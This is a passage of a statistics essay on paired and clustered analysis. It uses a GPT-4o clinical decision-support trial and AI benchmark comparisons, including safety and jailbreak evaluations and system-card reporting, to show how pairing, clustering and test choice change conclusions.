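Even a crossover may be unsuitable for skills that people use all day. A clinician who has spent a month with an AI assistant may keep some habits learned from it after losing access. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) therefore assigned each clinician to one condition for the whole trial. The participants were 103 clinical officers at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma. For 52 of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked their notes during consultations and warned of possible errors. The other 51 used the same record system without GPT-4o.

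Each officer's patients formed a cluster in this trial. The clusters were not pair-matched; the statistician randomised officers in blocks of four, six or eight. The analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 patients enrolled. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control arm. The crude odds ratio is 1.08, but the published estimate is 0.77 (95% CI 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13). Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported the published estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the crude failure rate was slightly higher in the AI arm.

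The published figure comes from a logistic mixed model with random effects for officers and clinics, so it relies largely on comparisons within clinics. The two arms were spread very unevenly across the clinics. Kawangware had 24 control patients and 329 AI patients, while Pipeline had 585 control patients and 90 AI patients. Zimmerman had 23% of the AI arm but only 9% of the control arm. If failures were more common at clinics with many AI patients, differences between clinics would make the AI look worse in the crude comparison.

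The paper does not give the number of failures at each clinic, so the split below is invented to show that this explanation is possible. The patient numbers and totals are real.

| Clinics | Control failures | AI failures | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with more AI patients | 52 of 1,511 (3.4%) | 88 of 3,291 (2.7%) | 0.77 |
| Eight with more control patients | 42 of 3,143 (1.3%) | 14 of 1,402 (1.0%) | 0.74 |
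| All 16 | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 1.08 |

The AI arm does better in both groups of clinics and worse overall, because 70% of its patients attended the clinics where failure was more common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Differences between officers could contribute similarly. A few busy officers with many failures can strongly affect a crude rate, while the mixed model attributes some of those failures to the officers themselves. Non-collapsibility cannot explain the reversal, since it moves an odds ratio towards 1 but not past it.

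The adjusted estimate is probably the better guide, provided the AI did not influence which patients each officer saw. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall one.

The two results also conflict less than they seem to. With the design effect of 1.5 that the researchers assumed when planning the trial, the 95% interval for the crude difference runs from about 6 fewer to 9 more failures per 1,000 patients, and the model's interval runs from 13 fewer to 1 more. Both intervals include no effect and a modest benefit. Pairing officers within each clinic before randomising them would probably have brought the crude and adjusted estimates closer together, as long as the paired officers saw similar numbers of patients.

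## What does pairing change in AI evaluation results?

When two language models answer the same questions once each, pairing typically halves the variance of the difference between their scores. This is the same reduction as doubling the number of questions would give, without any extra data. Pairing changes fewer conclusions than this suggests, because related questions, repeated comparisons and unreliable scoring can matter more.

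### The formulas evaluators use

Miller introduced many evaluators to paired and clustered standard errors. The formula for a paired comparison with clusters uses the difference dᵢ between the two models' scores on each of n questions:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄) )² )

The inner sum is over the questions in cluster c, and the outer sum is over the clusters. If every question is its own cluster, the formula gives almost exactly the ordinary paired standard error.

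In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) apply Miller's methods in inspect_evals, a collection of more than 70 evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute helped to create. They calculate both a paired and an unpaired interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that unpaired data are uncommon in AI evaluation, so evaluators can usually use the paired interval.

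One of Miller's invented examples shows that clustering can matter more than pairing. Two models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Their scores have a correlation of 0.37. Miller reports only the last row below, and the other rows follow from the same rounded figures.

| Analysis of the 2.7-point gap | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|
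| Unpaired, ignoring clusters | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Paired, ignoring clusters | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Unpaired, clustered by problem | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Paired, clustered by problem | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The gap is significant only if the analyst treats translations of the same problem as unrelated questions. Pairing the results without clustering the translations by problem would make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion.

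Miller also gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a true gap δ. For 80% power and a 0.05 cut-off, it is

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on a single question. Suppose there is no run noise, each model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their correlation is 0.5. V is then 1/12 with pairing and 1/6 without, so detecting a 3-point gap takes 727 questions with pairing and 1,454 without. Miller's figure for the paired case is 969, because the paper gives V as 1/9.

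### How much power pairing adds

Wang measured the noise in comparisons between more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on one question was close to p(1 − p), where p is the models' average accuracy. If the two models' scores were unrelated, the variance would be 2p(1 − p), so pairing roughly halves it, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the scores.

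Run noise explains why the correlation isn't higher. For most questions in Wang's data, a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average accuracy, describes these chances of success well. Its variance is p(1 − p)/2, which is half the variance of a single score. The other half is run noise, which two models don't share, so even two models with identical chances on every question would have a correlation of only 0.5.

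Averaging several runs raises this limit, just as larger clusters allow closer matching between villages. If the correlation between single runs is ρ, averaging K runs of each model raises it to

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

for two models with the same chances. With ρ = 0.5 and ten runs, this is 0.91. Pairing then cuts the variance by a factor of 11 instead of 2, so pairing and averaging achieve more together than separately. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show the same pattern for typical models with an accuracy of about 50%.

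| Analysis | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 2 to 4 |

In another example, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. Pairing gave a z-statistic of 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. This is good evidence that one series of checkpoints did better than the other on tasks like these, but weaker evidence that one training method is better, because each method had only one run. Wang also did not correct for clustering, although the 500 tasks come from just 12 code repositories.

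Pairing helps less when models mostly guess, because there is little shared difficulty to remove. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Wang found that models scoring near chance had almost independent results.

The choice between paired tests matters much less here than it did for villages. Wang shows that for yes-or-no outcomes, the paired standard error, the sign test and a bootstrap over questions give nearly the same answer in large samples. If, out of n questions, A alone succeeds on b and B alone on c, the sign test takes the variance of b − c to be b + c. The other two methods subtract (b − c)²/n from this, which is tiny unless the gap is large.

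With enough runs, a paired analysis can also detect differences too small to matter. Wang gives the example of two models with a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly. The difference is real, but if each model answered many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%.

### Comparing more than two models

A leaderboard encourages readers to compare every pair of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes, in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 0.05 level gave at least one false positive in 19.2% of simulations.

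The simplest remedy is Bonferroni's method, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. In the simulation, it reduced the rate to 4.2%. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted p-value is smaller than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly whether or not the analysis was paired, so pairing appeared to make no difference. The published accuracies and standard errors allow a further comparison that the paper does not make.

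| Analysis | Significant pairs before correction | After Bonferroni or Holm correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 5 | 1 |
| Paired | 5 | 3 |

Pairing therefore matters most after the correction, which lowers the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.0033. For example, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B differ by 3.8 points, with a p-value of about 0.02 in the unpaired analysis and about 0.003 in the paired one.

For the same two models, a paired test and a regression gave nearly the same result but fell on opposite sides of the significance cut-off. Mandujano Reyes fitted a linear mixed model, in which each score is the sum of a model effect, a random subject effect, a random question effect and noise. Its standard error was 1.30 points, compared with 1.28 for the paired test. The larger standard error raised the p-value to 0.0034, just above the cut-off.

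A larger discrepancy came from misspecifying the regression. The first version had random effects for subjects but not for questions, which made it effectively an unpaired analysis. Its standard error was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired one.

With two AI models and no clusters, the mixed model reproduces Miller's paired standard error exactly. It does not fully reproduce his clustered standard error for comparisons, because the subject effect is the same for every AI model and cancels out of any difference between two of them. If one AI model is relatively good at law and another at physics, the analyst needs to add a random effect for each combination of AI model and subject. The analyst can reasonably leave it out when drawing conclusions about these 14 subjects, but not about new ones.

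An unpaired test can make a leaderboard look less reliable than it is. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, used one to re-analyse the published MMLU accuracies of nine models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not significant. These were gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

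Chandrahas had only each model's overall accuracy, so the test had to be unpaired. Three of the eight gaps were not significant after correction, but with 14,042 questions, their p-values before correction were only about 0.02 to 0.03. A correlation of 0.1 between the models' answers would make all three significant even after correction, and the average correlation among Mandujano Reyes's six models was about 0.35. As Chandrahas says, three is therefore an upper bound on the number of nonsignificant gaps. If the questions are independent, a paired test would probably have found all eight gaps significant.

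### Errors that more questions do not remove

Many evaluations use a language model as a judge to score outputs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much scores depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for variation from these choices.

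The safety data came from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would halve the standard error but cost nine times as much.

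Adding questions does not reduce this error, so intervals that ignore it become less reliable as a benchmark grows. Suppose scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 50 points, and the average score varies across judges with a standard deviation of 3 points. A nominal 95% interval that ignores the judge then contains the true score 91% of the time with 100 questions, but only 25% of the time with 10,000.

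If a judge is equally strict with both systems, pairing cancels that strictness out of the difference between them, just as it cancels out a malaria season shared by paired villages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* relies on this when it compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Most of the noise in its comparisons came from the model, not the judge. Messing's percentages apply to single scores, so they probably overstate the error in a paired comparison with one judge. But a judge that prefers one system's style of answer biases every pair difference in the same direction. A second judge might reveal that bias, though pairing or adding questions would not.

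### Benchmarks with few questions

Miller's intervals assume that the average difference is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this assumption in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. For one model's accuracy on 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Normal and bootstrap intervals also missed the true value too often in small paired and clustered comparisons.

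The normal interval fails most visibly when the estimated standard error is zero. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, its normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. In a paired comparison on 20 questions, the normal interval for the difference has zero width if both systems get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. The systems could still disagree on as many as one in six similar questions.

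Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior distribution over plausible accuracies. In their simulations, these intervals had nearly the right coverage at every sample size. This was partly guaranteed, because the simulations drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the prior assumed. When the two distributions differed, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as intervals based on the normal approximation.

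### What hierarchical GLMs add

Some statisticians would replace these separate formulas with a single regression. The talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* calls Miller's approach "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" and instead recommends generalised linear models, which extend easily to ratings on an ordered scale, rankings and partial credit.

NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidance on such models, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's success rate on a fixed set of items, from generalised accuracy, its success rate on the wider population the items represent. NIST warns that evaluators who simply average scores may not make clear which accuracy they mean.

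For yes-or-no outcomes, a simple hierarchical model of this kind is

log(pᵢₛ / (1 − pᵢₛ)) = αₛ + uᵢ + v_cs

Here pᵢₛ is the chance that system s succeeds on item i, αₛ is the system's overall ability, and uᵢ is how easy the item is for all systems. The last term, v_cs, lets a system be unusually good or bad at item family c. Including uᵢ makes the analysis paired, and including v_cs accounts for clusters when comparing systems. The model also separates the variance into its sources and estimates each item's difficulty, which Keller and colleagues recommend as context for a result.

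Hierarchical models are most useful when a benchmark has many small categories. Suppose a safeguard improves the overall success rate by 4 points, but by 20 points in one category of 20 items. If the difference on a single item has a variance of 0.36, the standard error for that category is √(0.36/20), or 13 points. Suppose also that the true effects vary between categories with a standard deviation of 5 points. A hierarchical model, here a linear one for simplicity, then moves the category's estimate most of the way towards the average, keeping only this share of its distance from it:

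5² / (5² + 13.4²) = 0.12

The estimate becomes 4 + 0.12 × 16, or about 6 points. The largest raw result in a table of categories is usually an overestimate, and this calculation corrects for that.

For one comparison between two systems on many yes-or-no items, such a model adds little. In Mandujano Reyes's data, for example, the two standard errors were 1.28 and 1.30 points. The model also needs more assumptions. The analyst must estimate how much the v_cs vary, which is barely possible with three or four families of items. With so few families, the prior in a Bayesian version largely determines the width of the interval. The coefficients are odds ratios for a given item, and pooling items changes odds ratios, so the analyst should convert the coefficients into differences in success rates before comparing them with a paired test.

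### Rare safety failures

Safety evaluations often look for failures that occur in about 1% of cases. Suppose a baseline system produces harmful output on 12 of 1,000 prompts, and a system with a safeguard does so on 4 of the same 1,000. Both systems fail on 2 of the prompts, so only the baseline fails on 10 and only the safeguarded system fails on 2. Four standard tests give the following p-values.

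| Test | Keeps the pairs? | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's, exact | Yes | 0.039 |
| McNemar's, normal approximation | Yes | 0.021 |
| Fisher's exact test | No | 0.08 |
| Two-proportion z-test | No | 0.044 |

Fisher's exact test compares two independent groups by calculating how often a random division of all 16 failures between them would be at least as uneven as the observed one. Ignoring the pairing doubles the exact p-value and makes the result non-significant. But replacing an exact test with a normal approximation lowers the p-value by almost as much. With so few failures, the exact tests are safer.

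Pairing helps only to the extent that the two systems fail on the same prompts. When failures are rare, the unpaired variance of the difference in failure rates is roughly (p_A + p_B)/n, where p_A and p_B are the two failure rates. Pairing subtracts 2p_AB/n, where p_AB is the share of prompts on which both systems fail. In the example, this reduces the variance by a quarter, from 16/n² to 12/n². The next table shows different overlaps with the same totals of 12 and 4 failures.

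| Shared failures | Baseline alone fails | Safeguarded system alone fails | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |

The paired test removes prompts that both systems fail, so when there are none, it gives almost the same p-value as Fisher's test. This includes the case where a safeguard works perfectly. If the baseline fails on 12 prompts and the safeguarded system fails on none, both tests give about 0.0005.

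Rare failures tend to overlap little because each one is partly a matter of luck. Suppose both systems have an average failure rate p, and no prompt makes either of them fail more than a share m of the time. The correlation between their single runs can then be at most

(m − p) / (1 − p)

If the average failure rate is 1% and even the most dangerous prompt causes a failure only 10% of the time, this limit is 0.09, so pairing would reduce the variance by less than a tenth. Pairing can reduce the variance a great deal more if a few prompts make both systems fail almost every time, even when failures are just as rare overall.

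Running each prompt several times helps in the first situation. By the formula for averaged runs, ten runs per prompt raise the limit from 0.09 to 0.5. Repeated runs also show whether the failures are concentrated in a few prompts or spread over many.

With so few failures, the judge's errors matter too. If a second judge decided that one of the baseline's ten unshared failures was harmless, the split would become 9 to 2 and the exact p-value would rise from 0.039 to 0.065.

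### When the failures come from a few attack templates

Evaluators often generate attack prompts by inserting many harmful requests into a few templates, such as a role-play scenario. Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from four templates with 250 prompts each, and the 12 discordant prompts are divided as follows.

| Template | Baseline alone fails | Safeguarded system alone fails | Net reduction in failures |
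|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The safeguard does better on every template, which is the most favourable result possible for a sign test by template. The p-value is still 2/2⁴, or 0.125. The same limit would apply if the evaluation had used dozens of templates but only four had produced discordant prompts, because a sign test drops the ties.

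The p-value of 0.039 still holds for these 1,000 prompts if the runs are independent. The larger p-value applies to new templates, which attackers will keep inventing. An evaluator can report good evidence that the safeguard helps against these four attacks but only weak evidence that it would help against others.

Miller's clustered formula does not correct for having only four templates. Because the four net reductions happen to be similar, it gives a standard error of 0.20 percentage points, smaller than the 0.35 obtained by ignoring the templates. The z-statistic is then 4 and the p-value 0.00006. A paired t-test on the four net reductions allows for the small number of templates and gives a p-value of 0.04, but it assumes the reductions are normally distributed, which four values are too few to check.

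*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how badly such methods can fail for a single model's score. The test questions were school mathematics problems generated from templates. A score on 100 questions had a standard deviation of 2.7 points if each question came from a different template, and 9.2 points if the questions came from ten templates. With ten templates, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, intervals from resampling whole repositories contained the true score only 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one.

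Qiu estimates the intracluster correlation from other data, such as earlier evaluations, and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics questions, even with ten templates. A paired comparison would need the intracluster correlation of the differences, which is usually smaller than that of the scores. But even a small value matters with 250 prompts per template. If it is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.01, or about 3.5, and the safeguard's z-statistic falls from 2.3 to 1.2.

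Writing more templates before the evaluation starts is better than adding questions to each template. In Qiu's mathematics data, where the intracluster correlation was 0.74, doubling the number of questions per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%, while doubling the number of templates would reduce it by about 29%.

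## What should be concluded and reported when the analyses disagree?

P-values of 0.04 and 0.14 can be consistent with each other even though they fall on opposite sides of the usual cut-off. In 2006, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern pointed out that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one is often not itself significant. Suppose one study estimates an effect of 25 points and another estimates 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first result is significant, but the difference between them is 15 points with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14, so both studies could easily be measuring the same effect.

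Gelman (2005) had described the mistake a year earlier, after seeing a political scientist and a psychologist each try to explain why one effect was significant and another wasn't. His post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives a more extreme example, with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which correspond to z-statistics of 1.28 and 2.81. If these come from two runs of the same experiment, the two estimates differ by only 1.1 standard errors of the difference. For p-values of 0.04 and 0.14, they differ by 0.4 standard errors.

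This argument applies to separate experiments. Two analyses of the same data share most of their noise, so their results should be much closer. In a large trial with normally distributed differences, the paired t-test and the signed-rank test would give p-values as far apart as 0.04 and 0.14 less than 1% of the time. A gap that size therefore usually has a cause the analyst can find, such as a few extreme pairs, different weights or, as in the mask trial, a standard error that is probably too small.

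### What does "robust" mean?

When researchers call a result robust to a change of analysis, they may mean that the effect keeps its direction, that the estimate stays about the same size, or that the decision based on it stays the same. The mask trial's main result was robust in direction and size, but not in statistical significance.

For people who have to act on a result, a disagreement between analyses matters most when it changes their decision. Suppose a company will adopt a safeguard if it reduces harmful outputs by at least 2 percentage points. The company would adopt it whether the estimated reduction was 8 points or 4, but a change of analysis that lowered the estimate from 2.1 points to 1.9 would reverse the decision.

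Agreement between two tests is weak support if both have the same flaw. An analyst who applies the paired t-test and the signed-rank test to 400 patients' differences from eight pairs of clinics may get two tiny p-values, but both tests wrongly treat the patients as independent. Even when both tests are valid, the second adds little evidence. In a large trial of a treatment that has no effect, if the t-test gives a false positive, the signed-rank test also gives one about 80% of the time.

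A more useful check changes an assumption that could be wrong. For example, the analyst can use a randomisation test instead of relying on a model-based standard error, or have a second judge score the outputs.

### Reporting the better of two tests

Suppose an analyst runs two valid tests at the 0.05 level and reports whichever is significant. If there is no effect, the chance of a false positive is

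5% + 5% − P(both tests are significant)

The rate is 5% if the tests always agree and 10% if they are never significant together. In between, it depends on the correlation between the two test statistics. The table assumes a large trial.

| Correlation between the test statistics | Type I error rate of the better result |
|---|---|
| 0.98 (paired t-test and signed-rank test) | 6.0% |
| 0.9 | 7.0% |
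| 0.5 | 9.1% |
| 0 | 9.75% |

Choosing between a t-test and a signed-rank test does little harm on its own. But an analyst may also choose the outcome, weights, predictors and which clusters to exclude, and the results of those choices can be much less correlated. With k tests, the error rate can be as high as k × 5%.

A randomisation test can correct for this, as it can for the choice between paired and unpaired analysis. In the earlier example with eight pairs of clinics, the t-test gave the smallest of the three p-values, 0.004. If the analyst runs all three tests on each of the 256 possible assignments and keeps the smallest p-value each time, only four assignments give a value that low, so the corrected p-value is 4/256, or 0.016.

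The simpler solution is to choose the test before seeing the results. Medical journals encourage this through CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a set of reporting checklists. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to say where readers can find the statistical analysis plan, to explain any analyses they had not planned, and to label additional analyses as planned or post hoc.

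The analysis plan for a matched-pair trial should state the estimand, whether the analysis keeps the pairs, the level at which standard errors are clustered, the rule for zero differences and the test. A plan that says only that the analysis will "account for clustering" is too vague. Specifying these choices in advance prevents the researchers from choosing a convenient analysis later, but it doesn't make a faulty analysis valid.

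### Critics can choose their tests too

A critic who wants to dismiss a result can keep trying tests until one gives a non-significant result. Suppose the effect is real and each of two tests has 80% power. The chance that at least one misses it is 20% if they always agree, 36% if they are independent, and 40% if they never both miss it. A critic who picks a test with low power is almost certain to succeed. Abaluck made this complaint when he accused the mask trial's critics of "reverse p-hacking".

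Critics may also have to choose values that nobody specified in advance. Recht admitted that he had to "cheat a bit" by estimating the mask trial's intracluster correlation, 0.007, from its own data. This value was less favourable to his argument than the 0.01 to 0.02 that he said some practitioners suggest, which would have raised his one-sided p-value from 0.14 to between 0.18 and 0.25.

Recht also objected that the trial's paper tested nearly 200 hypotheses, and that none would have a p-value below 0.5 after a Bonferroni correction. That correction is reasonable for a result someone picked out of the 200 because it was significant, but it is far too strict for a main outcome chosen in advance.

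A criticism is more convincing if it would apply whatever the result had been. Combining pair indicators with standard errors clustered by village understates the variance in almost any large matched-pair trial, so correcting that error is fair even after publication. The objection that another valid test happens to give a larger p-value is much weaker.

### What happens when many analysts use the same data?

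Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, measured how much published findings depend on the analyst. Their team sampled 100 studies from 2009 to 2018 and selected one claim from each. For each claim, at least five analysts independently re-analysed the original data, using whatever method they thought best. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 re-analyses.

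| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Re-analyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Re-analyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Re-analyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original | 34% |
| Estimates within 0.20 standard deviations of the original | 57% |
| Claims supported by every re-analysis | 34% |
| Claims supported by more than half of the re-analyses | 80% |

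All five re-analyses supported the original claim for 34% of claims. If every re-analysis had the same independent 74% chance of supporting its claim, that figure would be only about 22%, so the disagreements were concentrated in some of the claims. Nearly half of the claims from experiments were supported by all five, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. The analysts' self-rated expertise and the sample size made no visible difference. The average effect was 0.49 standard deviations in the re-analyses, compared with 0.73 in the original studies.

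These figures reflect much more than the choice of test, because analysts could also define variables and process the data differently. A randomised trial with a registered outcome leaves analysts fewer choices. But the team excluded studies whose data were unavailable or whose published results it could not reproduce, which probably made the sample look more robust than the literature as a whole.

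In a multiverse analysis, a single analyst runs every reasonable combination of choices. This can show which choices a result depends on, but not which choice is correct. The share of significant results is also not the probability that an effect exists. In the earlier example of eight pairs of offices, one of them much larger than the rest, two of seven analyses were significant, and both used standard errors that were far too small. Adding logistic and Poisson versions of the model that treats tasks as independent would raise the count to four of nine without adding any evidence.

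### From pattern to conclusion

The table lists common disagreements. It assumes the analyst has already checked that both analyses use the same data.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Paired analysis significant, unpaired not | Paired units have similar outcomes | Rely on the paired analysis; the unpaired one is not evidence against an effect |
| Unpaired analysis significant, paired not | Few pairs, or little or negative correlation within them | Rely on the planned analysis if it is valid, and treat the evidence as weak |
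| GLM significant, randomisation test on its estimate not | The GLM's standard error is too small | Keep the estimate, widen the interval and do not claim an effect |
| Paired t-test significant, signed-rank test not | A few pairs have large differences | The average may have improved without most pairs improving; check how much depends on one pair |
| Estimates differ because the weights differ | The effect varies with cluster size, or chance | Lead with the estimate that suits the decision and report the other |
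| No test could have been significant | Too few clusters | Report every pair difference and draw no conclusion from the lack of significance |

When the estimated effect depends on the weights, the analyst should follow Gelman and Stern's advice and test the difference between the two estimates before concluding that the treatment works better in large clusters. In the office example, the estimated effect was 7.6 points with equal weight per task and 1.75 with equal weight per pair. A randomisation test on the gap of 5.8 points gives a p-value of 0.66, so the trial provides no evidence that the course worked better in larger offices.

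AI evaluations often have too few clusters. *Consort 2010 statement*, the 2012 CONSORT extension for cluster trials by Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues, cites a recommended minimum of four clusters per arm. If the clusters are matched, four pairs are still too few for a randomisation test to reach significance. Most cluster trials are larger. *Statistical analysis of publicly funded cluster randomised controlled trials* reviewed 86 trials and found a median of 44 clusters and a minimum of 7. SWE-bench Verified has 12 code repositories, and a safety test may use only a handful of attack templates.

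### What should an AI evaluation report?

Most of what a reader needs to judge a comparison between two AI systems has a counterpart in the CONSORT checklists.

| What to report | Why readers need it | Closest CONSORT requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The estimand, including the population of items and their weights | To tell whether two results measure the same thing | Whether objectives concern clusters, participants or both |
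| The pairing, including any differences in tools or settings | To know what cancels out of the comparison | Details of any matching |
| The cluster level, such as template or repository, and the number of clusters | To judge how far the result applies to new material | Definition and number of clusters |
| The number of items and of runs per item | To separate item noise from run noise | Number of participants analysed |
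| The paired difference with its interval, and both systems' scores | To see the size and precision of the effect | Results for each group, effect size and precision |
| The planned test, with a link to the plan | To rule out a choice made after seeing the results | Access to the analysis plan |
| All the alternative analyses, with their results | To see what the conclusion depends on | Other analyses, labelled as planned or post hoc |

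All of this can fit into one paragraph. Here is an example with invented figures:

> On 600 harmful requests built from 40 attack templates, the assistant gave harmful answers in 6.1% of runs with the new safeguard and 9.2% without it. Both versions attempted every request five times with the same tools and settings. Averaged over templates, the difference was −3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.3 to −0.9), a relative reduction of 34%. The planned test, a paired t-test on the 40 template averages, gave p = 0.007. A signed-rank test on the same averages gave p = 0.02. An unpaired test gave p = 0.11; a larger p-value is expected when both versions fail on the same templates. The difference stayed between −3.5 and −2.6 points when any one template was left out, and it was −2.8 points with a second judge model. These results cover one underlying model and attacks similar to these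 templates.

The paragraph reports and explains the non-significant unpaired test, so a critic cannot later present it as a discovery. An appendix could add the intracluster correlation of the differences to help other evaluators decide how many templates they need.

### How well do checklists work?

Campbell and colleagues ask trialists to report the intracluster correlation for each main outcome, but only 18% of reports did so in a review they cite of 300 cluster trials from 2000 to 2008. In the same review, 30% of the trials did not account for clustering in the analysis. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items. Those journals may have had higher standards anyway, so this does not prove that the checklist caused the difference.

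A complete report can still contain a faulty analysis. Researchers following CONSORT report how they took clustering into account, and "standard errors clustered by village" satisfies that item even when the model includes pair effects. But because the mask trial's researchers reported this detail, readers could identify the problem and estimate its size without the data.

Another CONSORT extension, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025), may fit AI evaluations more closely. It covers trials in which each cluster receives both treatments in a random order, much as two AI systems attempt the same families of items. The order matters for a hospital but not for an AI system that starts afresh on every item.

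### What do recent system cards report?

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for the rate at which each model refuses a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. It also defines a demanding estimand for conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's n attempts.

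The same card also says that a drop in safety on hateful image prompts "is not statistically significant", but does not name the test beside the claim. The lack of significance is weak reassurance because a small evaluation can easily miss a real decline. Suppose that, of 100 prompts, seven get a safe response from only the old model and three from only the new one. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.34, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 2. For a possible safety regression, the developer should decide in advance how large a decline would be tolerable and check whether the interval excludes a decline that large, which trial researchers call a non-inferiority design.

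Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1's score on factual questions as slightly below its predecessor's but "within error bars". This could mean that the models' separate intervals overlap, which is a poor test of the difference. If each score has a standard error of s, the 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.92s. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, however, a gap of 1.96s is already significant in a paired test. Reporting the paired difference with its own interval would remove the ambiguity.

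Comparisons between companies are usually harder to pair. Anthropic generally takes other developers' figures from their published results or public leaderboards. A paired analysis needs more than an overall score, and the other company may have used different tools or settings. Publishing the score on each item, with a description of the setup, would let others pair the results.

The number of items and the number of runs also matter. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's review of the earlier Fable 5 card, reports that Anthropic averaged most coding scores over five trials. OpenAI compared Astra with an older model on 20 recently disclosed software vulnerabilities. With one run per item, the smallest gap that an exact paired test can find significant on 20 items is 30 percentage points, which occurs when one model succeeds on six items that the other fails and the reverse never happens. Astra's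 success rate was much higher than the older model's, so the difference may well have been significant, but a benchmark this small would miss most ordinary improvements.

### Are significance tests worth keeping?

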